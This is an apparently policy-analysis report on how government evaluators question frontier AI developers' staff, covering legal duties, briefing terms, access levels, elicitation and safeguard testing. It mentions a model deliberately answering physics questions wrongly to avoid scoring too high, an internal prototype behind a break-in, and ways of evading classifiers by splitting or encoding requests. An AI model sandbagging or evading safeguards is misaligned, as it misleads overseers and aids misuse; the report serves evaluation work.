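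Switching off the logs stops a developer from learning the tests and preparing for them. But the developer's engineers also cannot see what went wrong when a test fails, so they can help only if the evaluators show them the prompts and output.

The regulation has no provision for interviews or oral explanations, so officials can obtain everything an employee sees on a screen but cannot require the employee to explain it. The company's defence is also in writing. It has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

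EU lawmakers could have drawn on the Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines. The Act's text, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, says the Commission may interview anyone who consents and record the interview. Under the same chapter, its officials may also demand explanations of a company's algorithms and question "key personnel" during an inspection. The AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

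The Future of Life Institute did not recommend a right to question staff when the Commission consulted on its draft rules. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) welcomed employee-level access and made seven recommendations, including longer evaluations and access to models without safeguards.

The omission leaves the AI Office free to invite engineers to a structured dialogue, and a company facing a possible fine has reason to send them. But the office cannot insist on a particular person. If it sends a formal question about why a classifier misses certain requests, a company lawyer who has never worked on a classifier can meet the legal duty by giving a correct and complete answer.

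The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the industry code that accompanies the Act, comes closer to the practical help evaluators need. Companies that follow its safety chapter promise independent external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. These include "engineering budgets and support", partly so that someone can check the results for software bugs or refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The companies also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

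Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These promises concern outside evaluators who work under the code, though, and give the AI Office's own scientists no right. A company could also provide "engineering support" by paying for the evaluators' engineers, without making its own engineers available for questions.

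### What a refusal or a wrong answer costs

The main American deterrent to false answers is Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, a general criminal law against knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. The law applies even when the speaker is not under oath, so it would almost certainly cover an engineer's answers to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

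Silence is usually safe too. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned a government official's convictions for concealment because he had no legal duty to disclose the facts. The judges rejected the idea that someone who starts talking to the government must tell it everything. An engineer at a voluntary briefing can therefore decline to answer a question, but any answer they give must not be made up. Deliberate half-truths are riskier than silence because an omission can make a statement false.

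A separate California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

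| Setting | Declining to answer | Giving a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | No set penalty, but a risk of official suspicion or a delayed launch | Up to five years in prison for a knowing, willful and material falsehood; no federal crime for an honest mistake |
| UK voluntary review | No set penalty; UK AISI may test less well or trust the company less | No penalty specific to UK AISI's reviews; general fraud law could cover a dishonest statement made for financial gain |
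| EU structured dialogue | No express fine; a formal request may follow | Uncertain, because the Act links fines for wrong information most clearly to formal requests |
| EU formal request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same, including for negligence |

American law thus penalizes individuals who lie, while EU law penalizes the company, even for carelessness. An engineer in Washington can therefore offer an honest guess with little legal risk, as long as they call it a guess. The same guess in a formal reply to Brussels could cost the company a great deal, so several people will check it first. Their checks will probably make the reply more accurate, but it will arrive too late to help with a test running that afternoon.

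Evaluators in Brussels can question engineers informally first, then formally request the few answers that matter. The engineers help officials ask the right questions, and the company has to stand behind its formal answers.

The immediate danger to a company is also smaller than the EU's maximum fine suggests. Christoph described the AI Office as seriously short of staff for its task and noted that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in the first year. The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Its July rules allow it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. The prospect of such an order could be more persuasive to a developer with a launch date than a fine several years away.

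### The engineer, the researcher, the policy lead and the lawyer

Which staff attend affects the answers at least as much as the requirement to answer. Public accounts of government reviews contain almost nothing about how different kinds of staff perform, so the comparison here is inferred from their jobs.

The engineer who built a safeguard knows details such as what text a classifier receives, where its threshold lies, and which shortcuts the team took to finish on time. Few documents record the shortcuts. But the engineer may know little about the rest of the system and may not want to describe a flaw in their own work, especially in front of a manager. Engineers who enjoy explaining things can also reveal a trade secret without noticing.

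A safety researcher usually has a wider view of how the model fails, and may remember which internal test gave an alarming result and which one the team dropped for lack of time. Researchers may hold back, though, because the company has not decided how to describe a result or because colleagues disagree about how serious it is. Someone who argued against the release and lost may also hesitate to reopen the argument in front of the government, and someone who approved the release has an interest in defending that decision.

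The policy lead knows the launch schedule, what the company has already promised officials and who can approve a change. This person mostly repeats what colleagues have said on technical matters, and has the most obvious reason to leave out anything that might delay the release. But without a policy lead at the briefing, engineers may agree on a sensible fix that nobody in the room has the authority to make. Anthropic brought both technical and policy staff to the Commerce Department in June.

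A company lawyer has reason to keep answers short, because they could later appear in a court case. But lawyers are also useful at a briefing because they can approve the release of confidential information immediately, where an engineer would have to go and ask, and can stop a nervous employee from presenting a guess as a fact. Because they represent the company, an employee whose interests differ from the company's may need separate advice.

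It is probably best for the policy lead and the lawyer to attend the opening discussion of scope and terms, then leave the technical session but stay reachable by phone. Companies may reasonably object that an engineer alone with federal officials risks criminal liability for a false statement. If a lawyer stays for that reason, the terms can limit the lawyer's role to advising on confidentiality and legal risk, so that the engineer still gives the technical answers.

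### Who chooses the people

No public document gives CAISI or UK AISI the right to choose whom they question. Anthropic promised in June to dedicate technical staff to government testing, but the promise did not include that right. Under the AI Act, the company decides who represents it.

There are good arguments for letting the company choose who attends. It knows who worked on each part of the model, and it can avoid taking someone away from urgent repairs. It may also want to keep the names of key staff from circulating, since foreign intelligence services would find a list of them useful. But a company will naturally send people who present well and agree with its position. An engineer who spent a month failing to fix a classifier may be a much better source, even if they present poorly.

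Evaluators often don't know the names of the people they need to question, so they can ask for them by role, such as the person who set the classifier's threshold or the person who ran the last round of attacks on it. The company then supplies the name, and explains why if it sends someone else. Evaluators should also be able to put the same question to a second person, because two engineers who worked on the same system may remember a decision differently.

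In a voluntary agreement, evaluators and developers could copy the European Commission's procedure for correcting answers given during inspections of online platforms. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023), only authorised representatives or staff are supposed to give explanations during an inspection. If an unauthorised employee answers anyway, the company gets a deadline for corrections. The Commission adds the correction to its file and keeps the original answer. It can fine the company for leaving a wrong answer by its staff uncorrected. A similar procedure would let a junior engineer speak without binding the company, and would prevent the company from quietly replacing an awkward answer.

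### Where they meet and who may enter

Evaluators can discuss classified tests and show the developer's staff the results in a secure government room, but engineers there are cut off from their own code, records and colleagues. Engineers who join by video from their office can look something up or bring in the person who knows, although evaluators cannot be sure who is listening off camera. Meeting at the company would give evaluators the best chance to see internal tools, at some risk of exposing their own tests. For most reviews, it would work well to meet first in person and then handle unclassified questions remotely, using the secure room only for matters that need it.

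Some of the US testing is classified, which makes it harder to choose staff. A security clearance normally requires US citizenship and can take months to get, while the June order gives the government access for at most 30 days. A company therefore has to nominate people for clearance long before anyone knows which part of a future model will have problems.

Evaluators can question an engineer who lacks clearance if they leave out the secret details. For example, they might ask when a classifier does not receive the output of a model's tools, without describing the attack that prompted the question. The engineer can answer correctly and still miss the problem, because they have not seen the attack. This is better than getting no answer, but it would be better to clear at least one engineer for each main safeguard.

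Many of the people who build these models are not American citizens. The June export controls applied a nationality rule that barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign engineer could not have accessed the model to investigate the bypass, even if they had written the safeguard. The same difficulty arises at UK AISI, where an American company's engineers are the foreigners.

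Governments have reason to be careful about foreign nationals, since a foreign state could put pressure on an employee who has family there. But a blanket ban may exclude the only person who understands a component. The two sides should identify any nationality restrictions before the review begins, so that the company can train a substitute or the evaluators can prepare questions that the engineer may lawfully answer in writing.

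### Trade secrets and non-disclosure

CAISI tests models from competing companies. An engineer who explains a new way of training a classifier may fear that the evaluators will pass the idea, even unintentionally, to a rival at the next review. Federal employees face criminal penalties under the Trade Secrets Act if they disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. But people from other agencies may join a review, so the company will want to know who receives its information and what they may do with it.

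In the June order, President Trump left the details of the confidentiality terms for later, including how the government would protect model weights and trade secrets, according to Mondaq. In the EU, appointed experts must commit to confidentiality and declare their interests. The Commission also considers their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to an expert if it gives reasons.

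Limits on how evaluators use an engineer's answers are as important as limits on disclosing them. A candid answer can also affect a decision on coverage or a government purchase, so companies would like evaluators to use it only for the evaluation. Evaluators would find it hard to keep a promise to do so if the answer revealed an urgent danger. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff at the start which officials will receive their answers, exclude purchasing officials from that group, and make an explicit exception for serious threats to the public.

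A non-disclosure agreement can also be too broad. If it covers even the fact that staff declined a question, the evaluators cannot explain why their conclusions are weak. Officials cannot honestly promise complete secrecy, because freedom-of-information law may apply to their notes.

### The employee who brings bad news

The most useful statement in a briefing may be one that an employee volunteers, such as "we never tested that". The employee takes a risk by saying it, because a manager may be in the room and the employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement that leaves unclear whether it applies to conversations with the government.

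Legal protections for employees who disclose risks to the government are uneven. California's frontier AI law protects employees who report certain dangers to a federal authority, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains a classifier's software might not be covered. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially tell officials about a suspected violation of the law. That immunity might not cover an employee who reports that a model is alarmingly good at breaking into networks, because a model can have that ability without anyone having violated the law.

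Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of the Act. It is unclear how much this helps an engineer employed in San Francisco. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* is broader, because it covers information about systemic risks that the employee has reasonable grounds to believe is true, whether or not it reveals an infringement. But the code lists non-retaliation among measures joined by "and/or", which makes it weaker than an outright promise.

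The terms of a review can fill much of this gap. The developer can promise in writing not to punish anyone for an honest statement to evaluators, and can confirm that its confidentiality agreements don't forbid such statements. The evaluators can give each employee a contact they can reach after the meeting without going through the company. Managers may worry that this would encourage complaints from people with a grudge or an incomplete view. Evaluators can address this by treating what they hear as a reason to run a test, and reporting a finding only if the test supports it.

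### Illustration: an agenda and terms for a first briefing

The following is an invented example for a voluntary review of an unreleased model, with about three hours for the first meeting. It does not reproduce any government's agreement.

| Time | Subject | Who speaks for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Purpose of the review, who will receive the answers, and what nobody may discuss in this room | Policy lead and lawyer |
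| 30 minutes | How the version under test differs from the version planned for release | Engineer responsible for the release |
| 45 minutes | The main safeguards and their known weaknesses | Engineers who built them |
| 15 minutes | Break; the policy lead leaves, and the lawyer remains on call | |
| 45 minutes | The most worrying internal results, and tests the company did not run | Safety researchers |
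| 15 minutes | Practical problems that could spoil the government's tests | Engineers |
| 10 minutes | Unanswered questions, with a name and a deadline for each | Everyone, with the policy lead back in the room |

The two sides would agree these terms beforehand:

1. Staff answer each question or decline it with a reason. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, and the company then has two working days to find someone who does.
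2. Speakers make clear whether they know something first-hand, heard it from a colleague or are guessing.
3. Evaluators request people by role. The company names them and explains any substitution, and evaluators may put the same question to a second person.
4. The company may correct an answer within five working days. The evaluators keep the original beside the correction.
5. A week before the meeting, the company tells the evaluators which staff lack clearances or face nationality restrictions. Those staff may answer suitable questions in writing.
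6. Staff mark trade secrets when they disclose them. Evaluators use that information only for the review, except where they see a serious threat to the public.
7. The confidentiality terms do not prevent evaluators from reporting that the briefing took place or that staff declined a question.
8. The company does not punish an employee for an honest statement to evaluators, in the meeting or afterwards, and gives every participant this promise in writing.
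9. If a refusal prevents the evaluators from reaching a conclusion, they tell the company first and give it three working days to reconsider. After that they record the gap in their report.

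## What information evaluators need from the developer

Three hours is too short to explain a frontier model in full, so evaluators have to work out which facts would change their tests. Researchers have written a good deal about the access to models and documents that outsiders need to test a model properly, but much less about access to staff.

### Research on levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model and train it further. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and tested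 the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor with black-box access tends to find only the failures they thought to look for. Outside-the-box information, such as documentation and the developer's internal test results, helps the auditor decide where to look.

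Casper and colleagues wrote in an appendix, under "technical assistance", that the developer's engineers could help auditors train the model further, design realistic tests and connect the model to tools. They also warned that an audit loses its independence if the developer can influence it at will. They suggested that auditors make specific requests for help and that the developer answer them in good faith.

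*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turned these distinctions into three levels and matched them to the EU code of practice. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, and versions with fewer safeguards | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, statements about internal tests, and the design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
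| AL2 | Further training by the evaluators, and a partial view of the internal workings | Tool settings and a detailed description of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | A full view of the internal workings and direct access to the classifiers | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and classifier thresholds | More than 20 business days |

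The 30 days in President Trump's June order include about 21 working days, so even the longest American review would barely meet the time requirement for the lowest level. Outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

None of the three levels includes access to staff, so a developer could provide AL3 without letting an evaluator speak to any of its engineers. Charnock and colleagues do mention a liaison to coordinate the evaluation, but mainly as a way to save the company time.

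Staff are more prominent in work on auditing whole companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists interviews among the things auditors may need, either to verify information or to explore topics the company has documented poorly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) groups interviews with walkthroughs and incident records in an "operational" category. These sources help auditors judge whether a company's procedures work in practice, which is hard to learn from the written procedures alone.

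*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines whether one kind of access can replace another. It simulates three audits with small neural networks as auditors, varying how much of a model's internals each network can access, how many queries it can make and how large it is. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access in measuring unfair treatment of two groups. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for a different one.

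Charnock and colleagues had been more sceptical about such trades, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outside however much an evaluator knows about the training data. The two papers are compatible if the success of such trades depends on the test. But Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers for two of their audits and openly available language models for the third, and did not test for dangerous capabilities. They also did not vary access to conversations with staff, so a government cannot use their results to judge how much model access a good briefing can replace.

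### Model versions and reduced-safeguard copies

Evaluators need to know which checkpoint of a model they are testing, because the model's name alone does not identify it. Checkpoints are copies that developers save during training, and later ones can be considerably more capable. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave UK AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The institute's first evaluation covered the older one. The newer one then became the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack from start to finish.

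A checkpoint's performance can also depend on how the company runs it. Compression or a faulty server configuration can weaken a model without anyone noticing, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government institutes whose ten members include the United States and the United Kingdom. The network advises evaluators to try a few test items first and compare the scores with the developer's. If the scores differ widely, an engineer who knows how the company runs the model may find the cause in minutes.

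A written list of changes between the tested version and the planned release is useful, and an engineer can explain which changes matter for which tests. If the developer has since trained the model further on long programming tasks, for example, evaluators should probably repeat the cyber tests but can keep the chemistry results. The developer may be reluctant to discuss the changes because the release isn't final or because they would reveal how it trains its models.

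Evaluators usually need the version of the model that customers use, to test its safeguards, and a version with reduced safeguards, to see what the model could do for someone who got past them.

"Reduced" safeguards can mean several things. A company can switch off the classifiers around a model but leave in place the training that makes the model refuse. To remove the refusals too, it has to supply a different version of the model, often called "helpful-only". Evaluators who don't know which version they have may mistake a refusal for inability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that scored models as failing when they refused tasks outright or stopped working on them without explanation.

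NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, and why. The engineer who prepared the copy of the model can also explain what a leftover refusal looks like, which is useful when the model gives no response.

Companies have good reason to be careful with these copies. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. Well-meaning evaluators can also cause harm. In UK AISI's July tests, models with key classifiers switched off acted against real targets.

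### Elicitation advice and how much it can matter

Even with the right version, evaluators can underestimate a model if they use it badly. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to get more out of a model, such as prompting it to break a task into steps, giving it a command line, or generating several answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have.

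A developer's staff have usually spent months learning what works on their own model. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic's reflections on an early audit by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the audit's methods. Anthropic never gave that help, so this is only its opinion, but it is striking that the company thought the audit had been too easy on its model.

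McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, measured how much it matters whether a model is told if its answers are right. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five sets of difficult tasks, and allowed far more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than testers normally do. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space, and could submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on each answer and five without.

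| Tasks | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath: 12 advanced mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench: 86 command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software engineering tasks | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
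| HealthBench: 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two sets were large but varied greatly between models, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems. On the programming tasks, testers already allow generous budgets, so there was less room for improvement. On HealthBench, even a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference.

Feedback also raised the average gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out whether an attempt worked, so a cyber test without feedback could understate the danger.

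The token budget can greatly affect results on cyber tests. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest task that a leading model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. An official who saw only the first figure might greatly underestimate the model.

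McFadyen and colleagues used simple, general methods and took no advice from the developers, so they showed how much evaluators can miss with a poor setting, and that they can discover some of this alone. But trying many budgets is expensive and slow. An engineer who has already run similar tests can say roughly where the model stopped improving, which could save several days of a 30-day review.

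Evaluators can take such advice without revealing the whole test. NAAIMES recommends dividing the tasks into a handful for exploration, a larger set for adjusting prompts and settings, and a separate set for the final score. Evaluators could show an engineer the first two sets and keep the third private.

A developer may still prefer to say little, because its best prompts and agent software have commercial value and giving evaluators good advice will often make the model look more dangerous.

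### A tool fault that hides a capability

Suppose evaluators give a model 50 cyber tasks and it solves 15, or 30%. A company engineer reads some of the logs and notices that a tool the model needs for ten of the tasks keeps returning an error. The model had solved only one of those ten. The evaluators repair the tool and rerun all ten, and the model solves six.

| | Solved before the repair | Solved after the repair |
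|---|---|---|
| 40 unaffected tasks | 14 | 14 |
| 10 affected tasks | 1 | 6 |
| All 50 tasks | 15 (30%) | 20 (40%) |

The briefing raised the measured risk from 30% to 40%, which the engineer's employer may not have wanted. If officials had set the threshold for stronger safeguards between those two figures, a single helpful remark from the engineer would have put the model over it.

If the evaluators had found the fault but couldn't repair the tool, they could have left out the ten affected tasks and reported 14 out of 40, or 35%. That would still have been too low, because the model did better on the affected tasks than on the others. It also mattered that they reran all ten tasks, because repeating only the nine failures would have kept a success that may have been luck while giving the model a second chance at the other nine.

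The example is invented, but such faults are common. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases where tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others where adding a missing tool improved performance by over 10%. Scoring can also go wrong. A bug in one METR test led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict marking in another led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5.

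Fixing scoring code can also make a problem look smaller. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes code that looked for a single capital letter as the model's answer and, in longer replies, often counted the word "I" as that answer. Once the code accepted only letters that were valid answers, a measured gap fell from 48 percentage points to 15.

A company's staff have a much stronger reason to mention faults that exaggerate a model's risk than faults that hide it. If they report only the first kind, the final result will be too favourable even if each correction is right. Evaluators should therefore ask directly whether anything in the set-up is limiting the model's performance.

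Evaluators don't have to wait for an engineer to notice what went wrong. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) explains how testers can search their own records for problems such as refusals. Evaluators who do this before a briefing can bring a specific error message, and the engineer can spend the time explaining it.

### Safeguard design and known weaknesses

If an AI system refuses a dangerous request, an evaluator with black-box access may not know whether the model refused or a classifier intervened. This affects which attack to test next. An attacker might get past the model's training by disguising the purpose of the request, while a classifier may be easier to defeat by putting the request in a code it doesn't recognise.

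Charnock and colleagues describe what a company could disclose about its safeguards, starting with a list of them and of known vulnerabilities. Fuller disclosure would cover the classifiers' design, error rates and thresholds, and eventually include direct access to the classifiers and their training data. Companies have already shared some of this with governments. Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters in May 2026 that Anthropic had given CAISI detailed documents on known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms.

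An engineer can explain how the parts work together, which is hard to see from a list. Suppose one classifier reads only the latest message, and another reads the whole conversation but runs on a small sample of users. An evaluator with accurate descriptions of both might still miss that most users could evade them by splitting a harmful request across several messages. The engineer can also describe attacks the team tried and failed to block.

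Evaluators who know the safeguards' weak points from the start can't measure how long an outsider would need to find them, and may neglect other weaknesses that the company doesn't know about. It would be better for evaluators to attack the safeguards without help for the first few days, record the results, and then attack again after hearing from the engineers. The first round is closer to what an ordinary attacker would face, while the second shows how well the safeguards would withstand someone with inside knowledge.

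Companies withhold these details mainly because a leak would give attackers instructions. They may also worry that a list of known weaknesses will look bad if someone later exploits one of them.

### Internal test results, including failures

A developer has normally tested a model for months before a government sees it. If the developer shares its results, evaluators can avoid repeating that work and concentrate on what the developer missed. They can also investigate cases where their own results differ. If the model solved a task in the developer's tests but fails it in the government's, one of the tests was probably set up incorrectly.

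In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, a company provides at least short statements about its tests, such as whether any internal result conflicts with the evaluators' findings. More useful disclosures include the methods, sample sizes and margins of error. The fullest include complete reports and transcripts. Evaluators can use transcripts to check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, and whether the company ran the test with safeguards switched on, which would make the model look less dangerous.

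Reports usually describe finished tests, so abandoned tests and strange results that nobody could reproduce tend to come up only in conversation. These are poor evidence by themselves, but they are often worth investigating.

Evaluators should be careful about when they see the developer's scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says outside assessments can both confirm a developer's claims and provide independent methods. These aims can conflict. An evaluator who knows that the developer measured 30% may stop improving the test once it gives the same score. But NAAIMES is right that early comparison helps to catch a badly configured model. A practical solution is to compare scores on ordinary public tests at the start, and to look at the developer's results on dangerous capabilities only after the evaluators have a first result of their own.

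A company may withhold a bad result because it could delay the launch or appear later in a lawsuit. It has a better reason to withhold a transcript of a biology test, which may contain dangerous information. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing hazardous details that are not central to the result, or showing the full version only to evaluators with strong security.

### Training facts that change how results are read

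Two models can get the same low score on a biology test for different reasons. One developer may have removed most dangerous material before training, so the model never learned it. Another may have left the material in and trained the model to avoid the subject. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of further training can bring suppressed abilities back. An evaluator who knows which method the developer used can decide whether further training is worth trying.

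High scores can also mislead. If the training data contained the questions from a public test, the model may be reproducing memorized answers. The test would then be nearly useless as a measure of skill, and evaluators would need to write new tasks.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because performing too well would count against it. Researchers who watched a model during training may know whether it showed similar behaviour and what triggered it.

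A modern training dataset is too large for an evaluator to read in a month, so evaluators have to rely on a summary. The developer's staff can make it much more useful by answering narrow questions about whether the company searched the data for a particular test, how it searched, and how much dangerous material it thinks got past the filters.

Companies probably guard information about training data most closely. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any frontier developer had disclosed more about training data to outside evaluators than their lowest level requires. A competitor could copy the methods for choosing and cleaning data, and copyright holders could use details of copyrighted material against the company in court. Rozen and Godoy reported that Google DeepMind would give CAISI access to its models and "data", but did not say whether that meant training data. Evaluators can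 often manage without the trade secrets, because a yes or no answer about one test or one type of material is usually enough to interpret the result.

### Internal use and incidents

Evaluators who test only models that are about to be released can miss serious problems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. The review in the June order takes place before a planned release, so it would not ordinarily have covered that prototype.

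Information about how the developer uses a model internally would help evaluators test how the model behaves when it works for long periods with little supervision. They would want to know what company systems it can reach, what it does in them, and whether it has ever ignored a restriction. They need some of this for their own protection, because a team about to give a model internet access should know if an earlier version has broken out of a test environment.

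An incident report normally covers what happened and what the company fixed. The people who handled it can also describe near misses, the warnings they overlooked and how sure they are about the cause.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident shows how tightly a company can limit this information. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The incident fell outside California's reporting requirement, which covers a narrow set of events related to death, injury and catastrophic risk. When the law doesn't require a company to report such an incident, a government might learn of it only if the company announces it or an employee reports it.

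Companies have reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing failures. They may also do so to protect customers or to avoid describing a security hole they haven't yet closed. Evaluators could start by asking for the type of incident and the model involved, and request names and technical details only once they know they need them.

### Threat knowledge that company staff cannot see

Sometimes the evaluators have information that the engineers need. A government may know which kinds of equipment a foreign intelligence service is trying to break into, or which part of an attack that service finds most difficult. A developer could use this information to build better safeguards, but engineers without a security clearance cannot receive it.

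When NIST announced its May agreements, it did not explain what company staff may see during classified tests, so the difficulties have to be inferred from how classified information works.

If evaluators can tell the company only that the model gives worrying help with "industrial systems", its engineers may block a wide range of harmless requests and still miss the dangerous one. Giving one engineer a security clearance helps only partly, because that engineer can't explain the problem to the colleagues who have to build the fix.

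A company also cannot properly challenge a finding it isn't allowed to see. Officials may have good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping an enemy from learning what worries them. But secret evidence can be wrong, and a developer that has to delay a product because of it will want more than officials' assurance that it is right.

The tool fault shows why this matters to the evaluators too. If the 50 tasks had been classified, the engineer could not have read the logs without clearance. The tool might have stayed broken, and officials would have received a score of 30% for a model capable of 40%.

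Evaluators can reduce this risk by building an unclassified set of tasks that uses the same tools and requires similar skills, but has different targets. Company engineers can inspect the logs from that set and help repair any faults before the evaluators run the classified tasks. If the model does something alarming in the classified test, the evaluators can try to reproduce the behaviour on an unclassified target and show the engineers the result. Some findings will depend too heavily on classified details for this to work, and only an engineer with security clearance can help with those.

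## Questions and answers while the tests run

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, are still the fullest public accounts of how government testers and company engineers interact during testing. They mainly cover attacks on safeguards and contain little about measuring what a model can do.

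The governments added almost nothing to the companies' accounts. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which appeared the next day, confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It refers readers to the company posts for the findings, as NIST did on 25 September. Nearly everything known about what the testers found and how well the repairs worked therefore comes from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success.

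### Opening briefing and set-up

The material that Anthropic and OpenAI handed over suggests what a first meeting would have to cover, though neither company described one. Anthropic gave trusted testers the design of its safeguards, records of known vulnerabilities, internal reports on the safeguards, and detailed content policies. The policies listed specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging an answer. OpenAI shared its internal guidance on biological misuse.

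Testers need the company's policies because they can't score an answer as a failure until they know what the company meant to block. The drawback is that the company then defines failure. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse as defined by OpenAI's policies, so a dangerous answer that those policies allowed might not have counted as a failure. Evaluators can get around this by scoring each answer twice, once against the company's policy and once against their own view of the danger.

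Setting up the tests took engineering work from the developers. Anthropic supplied configurations ranging from a model with no protection to one with full safeguards, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards and "helpful-only" models, and switched off particular safeguards so that UK AISI could test the others separately. It also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept locking the testers out.

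Both companies let testers see how the safeguards reacted to each attempt. Anthropic showed them its classifiers' scores. OpenAI let UK AISI read the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the models that monitor conversations for harmful content. With a score, a tester can tell whether an attempt nearly worked and whether a change to the prompt brought them closer, which a refusal alone doesn't show.

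### Questions during testing

OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI called the meetings "ad-hoc", and its technical teams joined to work on specific problems. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the government teams during "critical phases" and held frequent technical deep-dives. It did not say how long those phases lasted or which employees took part.

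Weekly meetings suit a three-month project, but a 30-day review would have room for only about four. Evaluators who waited for the next meeting to report a broken tool could lose a quarter of their time. A daily channel would be better for such faults, with the longer meetings kept for findings that need discussion. OpenAI's reported decision to keep experts in Washington during the GPT-5.6 tests would also have helped evaluators get faults handled quickly.

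OpenAI's engineers sometimes responded to UK AISI's results by building custom test configurations so that the institute could investigate a suspected weakness more closely.

A company can also tell from the questions what the evaluators are examining. An engineer who hears three questions about the same classifier may sensibly start improving it. Users benefit, but if the improvement reaches the version under test, the evaluators no longer know which version their score applies to. The company can avoid this by leaving the test version unchanged during a round of testing and making repairs between rounds. UK AISI and OpenAI worked roughly this way. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again.

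### Notice, reply and repair

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and use a computer for its user, shows how quickly a finding can lead to a repair. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the product's design, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use.

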